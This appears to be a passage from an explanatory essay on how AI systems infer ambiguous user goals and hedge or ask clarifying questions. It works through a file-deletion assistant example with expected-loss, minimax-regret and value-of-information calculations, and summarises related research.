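Rational Inverse Reasoning assigns zero probability to any goal that the demonstrator never achieved. If someone holds a mug over a coaster but puts it down elsewhere, the system rules out the coaster as the goal. It can handle a mistake that the demonstrator corrects, such as putting the mug in the wrong place before moving it to the right one. Young children can infer goals that they never see achieved. In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported that 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something often completed the intended action.

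Sometimes a demonstrator does as well as possible, but the learner doesn't know how limited their options were. Suppose another program had locked the 30 recent PDFs, so the person could delete only old files. Someone who meant P would have to choose from the same ten old PDFs as someone who meant PO. With random draws and the simplicity prior, the correct posteriors after three old PDFs would be 73% for P, 9% for O and 18% for PO. An assistant that didn't know about the locks would give P only 4%, because it would treat the absence of recent PDFs among the deleted files as evidence about what the person wanted.

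To infer a demonstrator's goals, a learner must account for which actions were available to the demonstrator, which may differ from those available to the learner. Freedman and colleagues studied errors about these available actions in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that they can be catastrophic. A more realistic model of human error would not fix them, because the demonstrator made no error.

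A learner may also have no way to represent what the person cares about. If the person is deleting everything from a cancelled project, and the assistant can describe files only by type and age, none of the rewards it can consider is correct. Its probabilities for P, O and PO will still add up to one, so it may be confident in one of them. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that when a system optimises only some of the features a person cares about, its behaviour can, under certain assumptions, become arbitrarily bad.

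Mistakes that are hard to explain can be a sign that the assistant is missing a feature. Suppose the person deletes an old PDF, a recent PDF and an old spreadsheet, all from the cancelled project. Each of the assistant's three rules treats at least one of these deletions as a mistake. The best-fitting β is about 0.5 under O and 0.3 under PO, and under P no positive β fits as well as random choice. The assistant can't tell from these values whether it is missing a feature or the person is careless.

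The assistant would get no such warning from three old PDFs, because all three rules fit them perfectly, so it would need some other reason to doubt its list of features. A robot could request a demonstration aimed at what the list is missing. Or a system could use inverse reward design, which treats even a reward written by the designer as only evidence of the intended one.

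## When can a system act without settling on one rule?

The assistant can act without knowing which rule the person meant. The simplest way to hedge is to delete only the 7 old PDFs on which P, O and PO agree. With other forms of hedging, the assistant may also act on files where the rules disagree, depending on how probable each rule is and how bad each mistake would be.

### Acting only where the rules agree

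Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call this approach the *unanimity principle*. Let H be the set of candidate rules, and let each example i pair an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ. The consistent rules C and the safe cases F are

C = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i}

F = {x : every h in C gives the same output for x}

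The system gives the shared output for any case in F and returns "don't know" for any other case. If H contains the intended rule, so does C, and every output the system gives for a case in F is correct. No method that is never wrong can answer more cases, because at least two outputs are still possible for any case outside F.

Khani and colleagues used the principle to translate questions about US geography into database queries. Given the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the system can build the query for a new question, "area of Ohio". It takes the parts of the query for "cities in Ohio", removes those for "cities in Iowa" and adds those for "area of Iowa". Every translation rule consistent with the examples gives this result, even though the examples may not show which word produced which part.

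After training on 600 questions, the system produced full queries for 59% of 280 new ones, and all of those queries were correct. The best existing system got 91.1% right but offered no guarantee. The perfect precision is encouraging because the researchers' assumptions about how words map to queries did not strictly hold for this data set.

The main drawback is that the system often gives no answer. When Khani and colleagues allowed for errors in the training examples, more rules counted as consistent and the safe set shrank. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a classifier that answers only when its examples force agreement. The classifier often made few errors but sometimes covered fewer cases than less strict methods.

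### Weighing the rules by probability

Unanimity gives a far-fetched rule the same veto as a likely one. A system that has a posterior can instead choose the action with the lowest *expected loss*:

choose the action a that minimises Σ Pr(r | D) × L(a, r)

where L(a, r) is the loss from action a if r is the intended rule, and the sum runs over all the rules. Suppose each wrong deletion costs 10 and each file wrongly kept costs 1. The posteriors are 4% for P, 32% for O and 64% for PO, if the three deleted files were random draws from those the person wanted gone.

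| Action | Loss if P is intended | Loss if O is intended | Loss if PO is intended | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 37 | 17 | 7 | 11.4 |
| Delete the 7 agreed files | 30 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Follow O | 130 | 0 | 100 | 69.2 |
| Follow P | 0 | 310 | 300 | 291.2 |
| Delete all 47 files | 100 | 300 | 400 | 356.0 |

The calculation also works one file at a time. Deleting a file is worthwhile only if the probability that the person wants it gone is above 10/11, or about 91%. That probability is 100% for the old PDFs, 32% for the other old files and 4% for the recent PDFs.

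The most probable rule can be a poor one to act on if its mistakes cause large losses. Here, deleting only the agreed files happens to be the same as following PO, which is also the most probable rule. But under the prior that measures length in bits, O is the most probable, at 62%, and following it would have an expected loss of 40.8, compared with 8.5 for deleting only the agreed files.

The choice is also less sensitive to how the person picked the examples. If the three files were just the first in the list, the posteriors are 44%, 44% and 11%. The expected loss is then 17.8 for the 7 agreed files, 68.9 for O and 171.1 for P, so the assistant should still delete only those 7.

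### If deletion can be undone

Wrong deletions matter less if the files go to a recycle bin. The next table keeps the 4/32/64 posterior and varies the penalty for a wrong deletion.

| Action | Wrong deletion costs 10 | Costs 1 | Costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 7 agreed files | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Follow O | 69.2 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Follow P | 291.2 | 32.0 | 6.1 |
| Delete all 47 files | 356.0 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

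The gap between O and the agreed files shrinks from 64.8 to 3.6 when the penalty for a wrong deletion is 1. Following O becomes the better choice when the penalty is below about 0.47, even though O is probably not what the person meant.

A recycle bin helps only if the person notices the mistake before emptying it. In the user reports about file damage by AI agents, 8% of users remained unaware of the harm. If the person overlooked 8% of wrong deletions, losing 10 on each, and restored the rest, losing 0.1 on each, the average loss per wrong deletion would be about 0.9. Following O would then have an expected loss of 7.3, and the assistant should go back to deleting only the agreed files.

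### Worst case and worst regret

Sometimes a system has a list of possible rules but no credible probabilities for them. Two well-known criteria for choosing an action need only the list. Let V(a, r) be the value of action a if r is the intended rule.

- *Maximin* chooses the action with the best worst case: maximise, over actions a, the minimum of V(a, r) over rules r.
- *Minimax regret* chooses the action that can fall least far short of the best one: minimise, over actions a, the maximum over rules r of [max V(a′, r) − V(a, r)], where a′ ranges over all actions.

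In the folder example, the assistant earns 1 point for each unwanted file it deletes and loses points for each wrong deletion. If the penalty is 10 points and the assistant treats files of the same kind alike, both criteria lead it to delete the 7 agreed files. If the penalty is 0.1, the two criteria and expected loss all lead to different choices.

| Action, if a wrong deletion costs 0.1 | Worst value | Worst regret | Expected loss |
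|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 7 agreed files | **7** | 30 | 4.4 |
| Follow O | 6 | 31 | **1.9** |
| Follow P | 4 | 13 | 6.1 |
| Delete all 47 files | 3 | **4** | 3.6 |

Under maximin, the system deletes only the agreed files because, if the person meant PO, any other deletion would lose something, however little. Maximin doesn't count the 30 unwanted files that would remain if the person meant P. Minimax regret counts those files as a missed opportunity, so the system deletes everything, but this method doesn't factor in P's probability, which is only 4%.

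Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which can produce odd results. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 10 and the assistant may treat similar files differently, minimizing the worst regret means also deleting one of the 30 recent PDFs. This reduces the worst regret from 30 to 29 but raises the expected loss from 4.4 to about 14. Splitting a group makes more sense in medicine, where giving patients different treatments limits the harm if one treatment turns out to be worse.

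Pessimism can also make training less effective. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied language models trained to score well on a reward model, which imitates human ratings. Too much of this training can raise the score while the answers get worse. To guard against this, the researchers considered all rewards within a certain distance of the learned one and hedged against either the worst value or the worst regret. On a separate reward model used for testing, the score peaked at 1.43 with the regret hedge, 0.79 with the value hedge, and 1.20 with PPO, a standard training method that uses neither. They explain that hedging against regret uses the learned reward's ranking of the answers, which hedging against the worst value can ignore.

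### Does anyone have to pick a hypothesis?

Economists have long studied such decisions. They call a quantity *partially identified* if the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range instead of a single value. Suppose two thirds of households answer a survey and 60% of those say yes. If we know nothing about the other households, the share of all households that would say yes could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. Surveying more households at the same response rate would not narrow this range.

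Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, criticises using Occam's razor to choose one hypothesis when the evidence supports several. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to choose among equally well-supported hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity, while admitting that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why scientists should choose only one. A decision-maker can keep every credible hypothesis and apply expected welfare, maximin or minimax regret to the whole set. In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio took this approach to climate policy, where several dozen groups maintain different models and nobody has established which is best.

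In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) accept that simplicity can matter for computation, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Their argument is convincing about action, since the assistant could choose among the five actions in the first table without accepting any rule. Simplicity can still be useful, because the spreadsheet tests suggest that a rule's length is some evidence of what users want. A system can include that evidence in its prior and still hedge.

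### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A person who writes a reward for a robot may also leave the task underdetermined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps without lava and doesn't think to include a penalty for it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward literally, it may drive into it.

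*Inverse reward design* treats the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment:

Pr(w | w̃, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ) × Pr(w) ÷ Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights for the true reward, w̃ is the stated reward and M is the training environment. φ describes the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, such as how much grass and dirt the robot crosses. β measures how well Alice designs rewards, and Z(w) corrects for how easy it is to score well under w. Since there is no lava in M, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava explains Alice's choice as well as one with no penalty.

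If the robot maximises expected reward under this uncertainty, it is in effect planning with the average of the candidate rewards. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average reward is neutral, and the robot may cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of likely rewards. In the folder example, minimising expected loss is cautious only because wrongly deleting a file is worse than wrongly keeping one.

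In simple grid worlds, this robot avoided the lava. It also coped with a test in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. It headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first sorted each square into one of the familiar terrain types. The robot then had more trouble finding a reward that matched the resulting behaviour, and it also had to work out how uncertain that reward was.

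Worst-case planning needs a reference point. If one action counts as zero under every reward, the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. This is why maximin never deleted a disputed file when leaving it in place counted as zero. In an initial comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training, but they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

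The robot's caution applies to anything new. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

### Predictors that disagree

Hedging requires a varied set of candidate rules, and training several neural networks separately may not produce that variety, as the experiments with digits and vehicles showed.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method for deliberately finding different rules. Suppose every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could use either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with several output "heads", each of which must label the training photos correctly. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photos from a new setting, which might include cows on sand. One head may then learn the animal and another the background.

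DivDis then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose a head. In one test, all the waterbirds in the training photos appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. DivDis with two heads was right 82.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks. A system could also keep both heads and act only where they agree, though this experiment didn't test that.

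Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the digits and vehicles varied independently in the unlabelled images, while D-BAT, a similar method, worked best when their usual pairing was reversed. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix of unlabelled images moved away from a method's optimum.

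Accuracy also depended on the choice of network and its earlier training, and using the second-best option instead of the best lowered it by up to 20 points. Training more than two predictors didn't meaningfully help. If none of the predictors has learned the intended rule, choosing among them later can't recover it.

### Searching for situations that separate the goals

Minimax regret can also guide the choice of training situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Like the CoinRun agent, the mouse could learn to go to the reward's usual place instead of to the reward.

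Ordinary training maximises the average reward. If the cheese is outside the corner in only a tiny share of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner still gets a nearly perfect average. The researchers prove that training can settle on such a mouse whenever this share is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates.

Their alternative is to minimise

max over mazes θ of [max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)]

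where π is the mouse's behaviour, π′ is any other behaviour and V is the expected reward. An adversary looks for mazes where the mouse does much worse than it could. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse trains on more of them. The researchers prove that a mouse within ε of the best possible score on this criterion is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available mazes.

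Worst-case value doesn't give the same protection. If no mouse can earn much in some mazes, the low scores there may set the worst-case value, which then wouldn't reflect the mazes where a better goal would have helped.

In the experiments, ordinary training usually produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The most advanced version succeeded even at one in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available. With a practical estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a harder game with keys and chests.

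This approach hedges over situations and assumes that the goal is known. Once the adversary finds a maze that separates the cheese from the corner, the reward has to favour the cheese reliably. The assistant has no such signal for a recent PDF, since nobody has told it whether the person wants that file deleted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work the cases where the goal is unclear.

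### Hedging needs a prior too

A system that hedges between rules still has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include. Suppose the assistant includes every possible way of dividing the remaining 47 files into "delete" and "keep". For each file, half of the consistent rules delete it and half keep it, so the rules never agree on any of them. An AI textbook on artint.info makes the general point that a learner with no restriction on its rules can conclude nothing about new cases.

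Probabilities don't help if all these rules are equally likely, because each file then has a 50% chance of being unwanted. Whatever the examples were, the assistant would delete nothing if the penalty for a wrong deletion were 10, and everything if it were 0.1.

Adding even one rule can matter. "Delete these three files" fits the demonstrations and, under unanimity, would block every further deletion. It also covers so few files that, with random draws, the three deletions are 37 times more probable under it than under PO. To keep the chance that an old PDF is unwanted above 91%, the assistant's prior has to make this rule at least 237 times less probable than PO. Eight extra symbols would be enough under a prior that halves with each symbol. So the assistant still needs a preference for simplicity, or some other reason to discount strange rules, before it can delete anything.

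Dominitz and Manski describe the same difficulty for any decision-maker. Decision theory doesn't determine the right list of possibilities to consider. If the list is too short, some reasonable actions will wrongly look inferior, and if it is too long, some poor actions will look defensible.

### When the intended rule is missing

Agreement among the candidate rules guarantees a correct answer only if the intended rule is one of them. Suppose the person is clearing out a cancelled project, and only two of the seven remaining old PDFs belong to it. P, O and PO all select the seven for deletion, so the assistant deletes them, including five the person wanted to keep. The loss is 50, although the assistant had calculated no risk.

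*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) explains that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the system assumes that one of its candidate rules is correct. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it further away from her, but the robot can't represent distance from a person. It may then change another part of its objective that she was happy with. The paper proposes that a robot should learn less from a correction that makes little sense under any of its candidate objectives.

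That safeguard works only if the mismatch is visible. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a robot may explain the person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong objective and dismiss the rest as slight noise. This is more likely with a rich set of objectives, because one of them will often fit. Adding rules to the list makes it more likely to contain the intended one, but can also make it harder to notice when the intended one is missing.

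### When doing less is the risky choice

Deleting only the agreed files is cautious because a file left in place does little harm. In other tasks, leaving things alone is dangerous. Manski gives the example of choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. Monitoring avoids side effects, but the illness may get worse.

In the earlier backup example, suppose the person will wipe the disk after the assistant has saved the rest of the files, and the loss is 10 for each wanted file that isn't saved and 1 for each unwanted file that is. With the same posteriors, saving only the 7 agreed files has an expected loss of 44, while saving all 17 remaining old files has an expected loss of 18.8. A file is now worth saving if there is more than about a 9% chance that the person wants it. Saving all 47 files has an expected loss of 35.6, but the loss is at most 40 whichever of the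 three rules the person meant, compared with up to 300 for saving only the agreed files.

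## When is a question worth asking, and which one?

Deleting only the 7 agreed files leaves an expected loss of 4.4, because the person may also have wanted other files gone. The person's answer to a question could remove much of that loss. Whether the assistant should ask depends on how much better it could act with the answer and how much trouble the question causes.

### What an answer is worth

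The *value of information* of a question is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer. For a question q with possible answers y,

VoI(q) = min E[L(a, r)] − Σ Pr(y) × min E[L(a, r) | y]

where each minimum is over the actions a, E averages over the rules r according to their probabilities, and the sum runs over the answers. The system subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value, and asks the best question if the result is positive. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language models and trace the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

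Suppose the posteriors are again 4% for P, 32% for O and 64% for PO, and the assistant considers asking, "Should this old Word document go too?"

1. The person says yes if they meant O, which has a probability of 32%. The assistant then deletes all 17 old files and loses nothing.
2. Otherwise they say no. P now has a probability of about 6% and PO 94%. The best action is still to delete the 7 agreed files, with an expected loss of about 1.8.

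The expected loss after asking, averaged over both answers, is 0.68 × 1.8, or about 1.2. Without the question it is 4.4, so the question is worth 3.2.

Asking "Should this recent PDF go?" is worth less. The person says yes only if they meant P. A "no" leaves O at one third and PO at two thirds, so the expected loss after a "no" is 3.3. Averaged over both answers, the expected loss is 3.2, which makes the question worth 1.2.

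In this example, only a "yes" changes what the assistant does, so the value of a question is the chance of a "yes" times the number of extra files it would allow the assistant to delete. Asking about the Word document is worth 3.2 (32% of 10), and asking about the recent PDF is worth 1.2 (4% of 30). Asking about another old PDF is worth nothing, because all three rules predict the same answer.

The burden of answering a question has to be measured in the same units as the losses. If answering bothers the person as much as finding one unwanted file still in the folder, the burden is 1. The assistant should then ask about the Word document. If the person says no, the question about the recent PDF is worth 1.8, so the assistant should ask that too.

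A single question offering all three rules would be worth the full 4.4, but the person would have more to read. *Choose, Don't Label* selects multiple-choice questions by weighing how many programs each answer would eliminate against how complicated the question is.

If the assistant's probabilities are right, an answer can't increase its expected loss, leaving aside the burden of asking, because the assistant can still do what it would have done without the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this well-known result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also point out that information is worthless to a system that would act the same way after every answer.

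### Value and information can disagree

Many systems instead choose the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is −Σ Pr(r) × log₂ Pr(r), in bits. A question's *expected information gain* is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The question about the Word document has an expected gain of 0.90 bits, and the one about the recent PDF has 0.24 bits.

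Both measures favour the Word document here, but they can disagree if the probabilities or the losses change.

| Situation | Word document: value | Word document: bits | Recent PDF: value | Recent PDF: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files drawn at random (4% P, 32% O, 64% PO) | 3.2 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| The same, but a wrong deletion costs 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Office records as priors (10%, 30%, 60%) | 3.0 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 0.47 |
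| Simplicity prior alone (44%, 44%, 11%) | 4.4 | 0.99 | 13.3 | 0.99 |

With the simplicity prior alone, the two questions provide equal information. But the one about the recent PDF is worth three times as much, because P and O are equally probable and a "yes" to it settles what to do with 30 files instead of 10.

In the second row, a mistaken deletion does so little harm that the assistant would delete all the old files without asking. The largest remaining risk is that the person also wanted the recent PDFs gone, so it becomes better to ask about those. The information gain doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on losses.

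Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is the special case of the value of information in which the system's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. That reward may suit a scientist who wants to know which hypothesis is true, but the person with the folder cares about what happens to the files.

An assistant that asks questions instead of guessing therefore still has to choose a prior. To know what to ask, it needs some idea of which rules are plausible and how bad each mistake would be.

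### Finding a case on which the programs differ

The folder has only three kinds of file left, so the useful questions are easy to find. They are harder to find for a program synthesizer, which may have billions of consistent programs and a long document to run them on. It can look for a *distinguishing input*, an input on which two consistent programs give different results. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a synthesizer that finds two programs that fit the examples, then a distinguishing input for them.

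*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) adapts the idea to extracting data from text. The system takes its questions from the user's document instead of inventing inputs. It compares the top-ranked program with up to ten alternatives and finds the first place where their outputs differ. In one example, a user wants the authors' names from a bibliography, and the system asks whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can also choose neither. The system adds each choice as another example and searches for programs again.

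Mayer and colleagues also built an interface that describes the current program in English and lists alternatives for each part. They tested this interface and the one that asks questions on 29 people, most of whom could program, using a list of banks, a page of search results and a scientific log. People made fewer errors with either interface than with highlighting alone, and took about as long. The evidence for fewer errors is stronger for the questions (p = 0.01) than for the program descriptions (p = 0.06).

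People also preferred the questions, rating them 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for the descriptions. When each feature was available, 27 people used the questions and only 13 opened the program viewer. However, more than 50 others quit the study before the end, so the ratings come from the more persistent users.

The first disagreement in a document isn't necessarily the best one to ask about, and later systems score the possible questions:

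- *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a score that is higher if every possible answer leads to a highly ranked program. The system stops asking when it doubts that any question would help.
- *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) picks the question that leaves the least entropy over the candidate programs. It looks only one question ahead.
- *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* compares choosing by the number of programs a question eliminates on average with choosing by the number it eliminates in the worst case. The worst-case method gave the best balance between rounds of questions and computing time, which surprised the researchers because the other method also uses the system's probabilities.

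None of these scores depends on how much harm a wrong program would do.

### Feedback on part of a rule

A user who can read the proposed program may know which part is wrong. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes the task of finding the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. One candidate program returned the pair that came first in alphabetical order, which happened to fit all the examples. To rule it out with another example, the programmer had to invent a string whose most frequent pair came late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy". It would have been easier to tell the synthesizer not to use the alphabetical minimum.

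Their system lets a programmer mark a sequence of operations that the program must not contain, must contain or must begin with. Such feedback can also rule out programs that no example can. Examples distinguish two programs only if the programs give different results for some input. A program that needlessly reverses a list twice gives the same results as one that doesn't, so no number of examples will remove the extra steps.

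Peleg and colleagues tested the system with 32 developers, most of whom had never used the programming language. One group could give only examples, another only feedback on parts, and a third could give both. In one task, the median time per round was 132 seconds with examples and 60 seconds with feedback on parts, but the median number of rounds rose from two to eight. The total time did not differ significantly in any task.

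Developers who could give only feedback on parts were also less likely to get a working program. In the three tasks, 78%, 57% and 87% of those who accepted a program had one that worked, compared with 100%, 73% and 90% of those who used examples. The group with both options mostly chose feedback on parts, and its results were closer to the examples group's. Peleg and colleagues recommend offering both.

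In the folder, the assistant could ask, "Does the age of a file matter?" The answer is no under P and yes under O and PO, so this question separates the rules in the same way as asking about the recent PDF and is also worth 1.2. The choice between the two questions depends on which one the person can answer more easily and reliably.

### Asking for labels

In machine learning, *active learning* means that the learner chooses which cases a person should label. A simple method is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the case where the learner's top prediction has the lowest probability. If a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles, it should be unsure about a blue square, and labelling one would show whether colour or shape matters.

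This works only if the learner has noticed both features. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) tested it on photos of waterbirds and landbirds in which 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. A model pretrained on a large collection of other images picked out many of the mismatched photos, such as a landbird over water. It needed only a fifth as many labels as with random selection to reach the same accuracy.

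That was the largest gain, and on three other data sets random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own cases, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that the type of bird and the background were much easier to tell apart in the pretrained model's internal representations, which may explain the difference.

An overconfident learner, like the networks in the digit and vehicle experiments, would see no reason to ask about a mismatched photo.

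### Active task disambiguation

A language model can generate the list of candidate rules it lacks. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to choose questions. The paper divides a task into requirements, which a solution either meets or doesn't, and context, which makes some solutions more likely than others. Let H be the set of solutions that meet the stated requirements, and H* the set of solutions the user would accept. The task is ambiguous if H contains all of H* and at least one other solution.

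By this definition, ambiguity is a property of the task, not the model. A model may have low confidence on a clear task because the task is difficult, or high confidence on an ambiguous one. In the folder, H contains P, O and PO, while H* contains only the rule the person meant.

The method has five steps:

1. The model generates a varied set of solutions that meet the requirements so far, for example 20.
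2. It generates several candidate questions, for example five.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It scores each question by its expected information gain minus the cost of asking, which was constant in the experiments.
5. It asks the question with the highest score and adds the answer to the requirements.

The score treats all the solutions in H as equally likely, because the model's probabilities may not match the user's preferences. The best yes-or-no question then divides the solutions in half. With 20 solutions, a 10–10 split provides 1 bit of information, a 15–5 split provides 0.81 bits, and a 19–1 split provides 0.29 bits.

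Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. A question could list every solution for the user to choose from, but the user would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions with a few answers that divide the solutions evenly.

They first tested the method on a game in which a model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Another model answered them. After each answer, the guessing model listed ten animals in order of likelihood. It scored 10 if the right animal was at the top and 0 if that animal was missing. The table shows average scores after ten questions.

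| How the model chose its questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one by judgment | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Information gain, solutions equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Information gain, using the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Treating the solutions as equally likely worked best for all three models, though for GPT-4o-mini it was only slightly better than using the model's own judgment. The last row shows the risk of using whatever prior is available. The models' own probabilities made the questions worse, presumably because they were concentrated on animals that were not the answer.

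The second test was writing Python functions from short descriptions. One description asks for a function that removes from a list all elements that occur more than once. For 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, this could mean returning 4, 3, 5 or just 3. The model could ask a yes-or-no question about whether a test case was correct, or an open question about what the output should be for a given input. The next table gives the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests after four yes-or-no questions. HumanEval problems are fairly simple, and APPS problems are harder.

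| Model | HumanEval, ordinary questions | HumanEval, by information gain | APPS, ordinary questions | APPS, by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 65.8 | 18.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.8 | 87.5 | 60.1 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 62.9 | 75.3 |

Open questions usually led to better programs than yes-or-no questions. With open questions chosen by information gain, GPT-4o-mini reached 87.2% on APPS, up from about 36% before any questions. But a person would find it harder to supply a correct output than to confirm one.

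Kobalczyk and colleagues report that the method helps more capable models less. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern on HumanEval, where it gained only two points, but not on APPS, where it gained 12, more than any other model in the table. All of these models are now old, and current ones may gain different amounts. Extra test cases can also help a model solve a clear but difficult problem, so some of the improvement may not come from resolving ambiguity.

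The method doesn't specify when to stop asking. It also needs many calls to the model, about 125 for each question in the animal game, because the model has to answer five questions about each of 20 animals.

### Knowing when to stop

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring questions. Their system answers ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user, and they built a second version that differs only in choosing its own questions by information gain. With a small Llama model, the original's best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. It kept asking questions to reduce its uncertainty even when its answer was unlikely to improve.

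When the user could correct a wrong answer, the information-gain version scored slightly higher than the original, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6. The original version asked fewer questions in this setting because a correction also provides information. An assistant that moves deleted files to a recycle bin could likewise act first and rely on the person to correct mistakes, provided that the person checks.

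Dong and colleagues tested using the value of information to decide when to ask questions in a game that mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10. When each question deducted 0.05 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with this method, compared with 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives, such as asking until the model is 90% confident. When each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A system with accurate probabilities should on average do no worse than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

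*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Computing this score requires knowing the goal, so it is more useful for training a system than for deciding what to ask a new user.

### When the answer is wrong

The calculations for the folder assume that the person always answers correctly. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume this too, but note that people may answer incorrectly or not know the answer.

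Even a small error rate can matter when mistakes are serious. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, perhaps because they confuse one document with another. A "yes" about the Word document then raises the probability of O from 32% to only 81%. The assistant needs about 91% to delete the other old files, so it would do the same thing after either answer, and the question is worth nothing. With an error rate of 1%, the question is worth 2.5 instead of 3.2. Its value reaches zero at an error rate of about 4.5%.

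The assistant does more damage if it doesn't allow for errors in the person's answers. If it trusts every answer and the person is wrong 10% of the time, its expected loss is 8.3, almost twice the 4.4 it would have had without asking.

### When none of the candidate rules is right

A truthful answer can also mislead if the model used to interpret it is wrong. Statisticians call a model *well-specified* if some setting of its unknowns gives the true probabilities of the observations, as *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains. Information gain also depends on the assumed model, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for ways to choose experiments when that model may be wrong.

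Suppose again that the person is clearing out a cancelled project, whose only remaining files are two of the seven old PDFs and the Word document. The assistant asks about the Word document, and the person truthfully says yes. Of the assistant's three rules, only O fits this answer, so the assistant becomes certain of O and deletes all 17 old files. The person wanted to keep 14 of them, so the loss is 140. If the assistant had deleted the 7 agreed files without asking, the loss would have been 51.

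More questions of the same kind may not reveal the mistake. If the assistant also asked about a recent PDF, the person would say no, as O predicts. The assistant calculates that a question about one of the old PDFs has no value, because P, O and PO all predict a "yes". But the person wants to keep five of those seven files, so there is a 71% chance they would say no, which none of the three rules predicts.

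## Do systems ask when they should, and do people's answers help?

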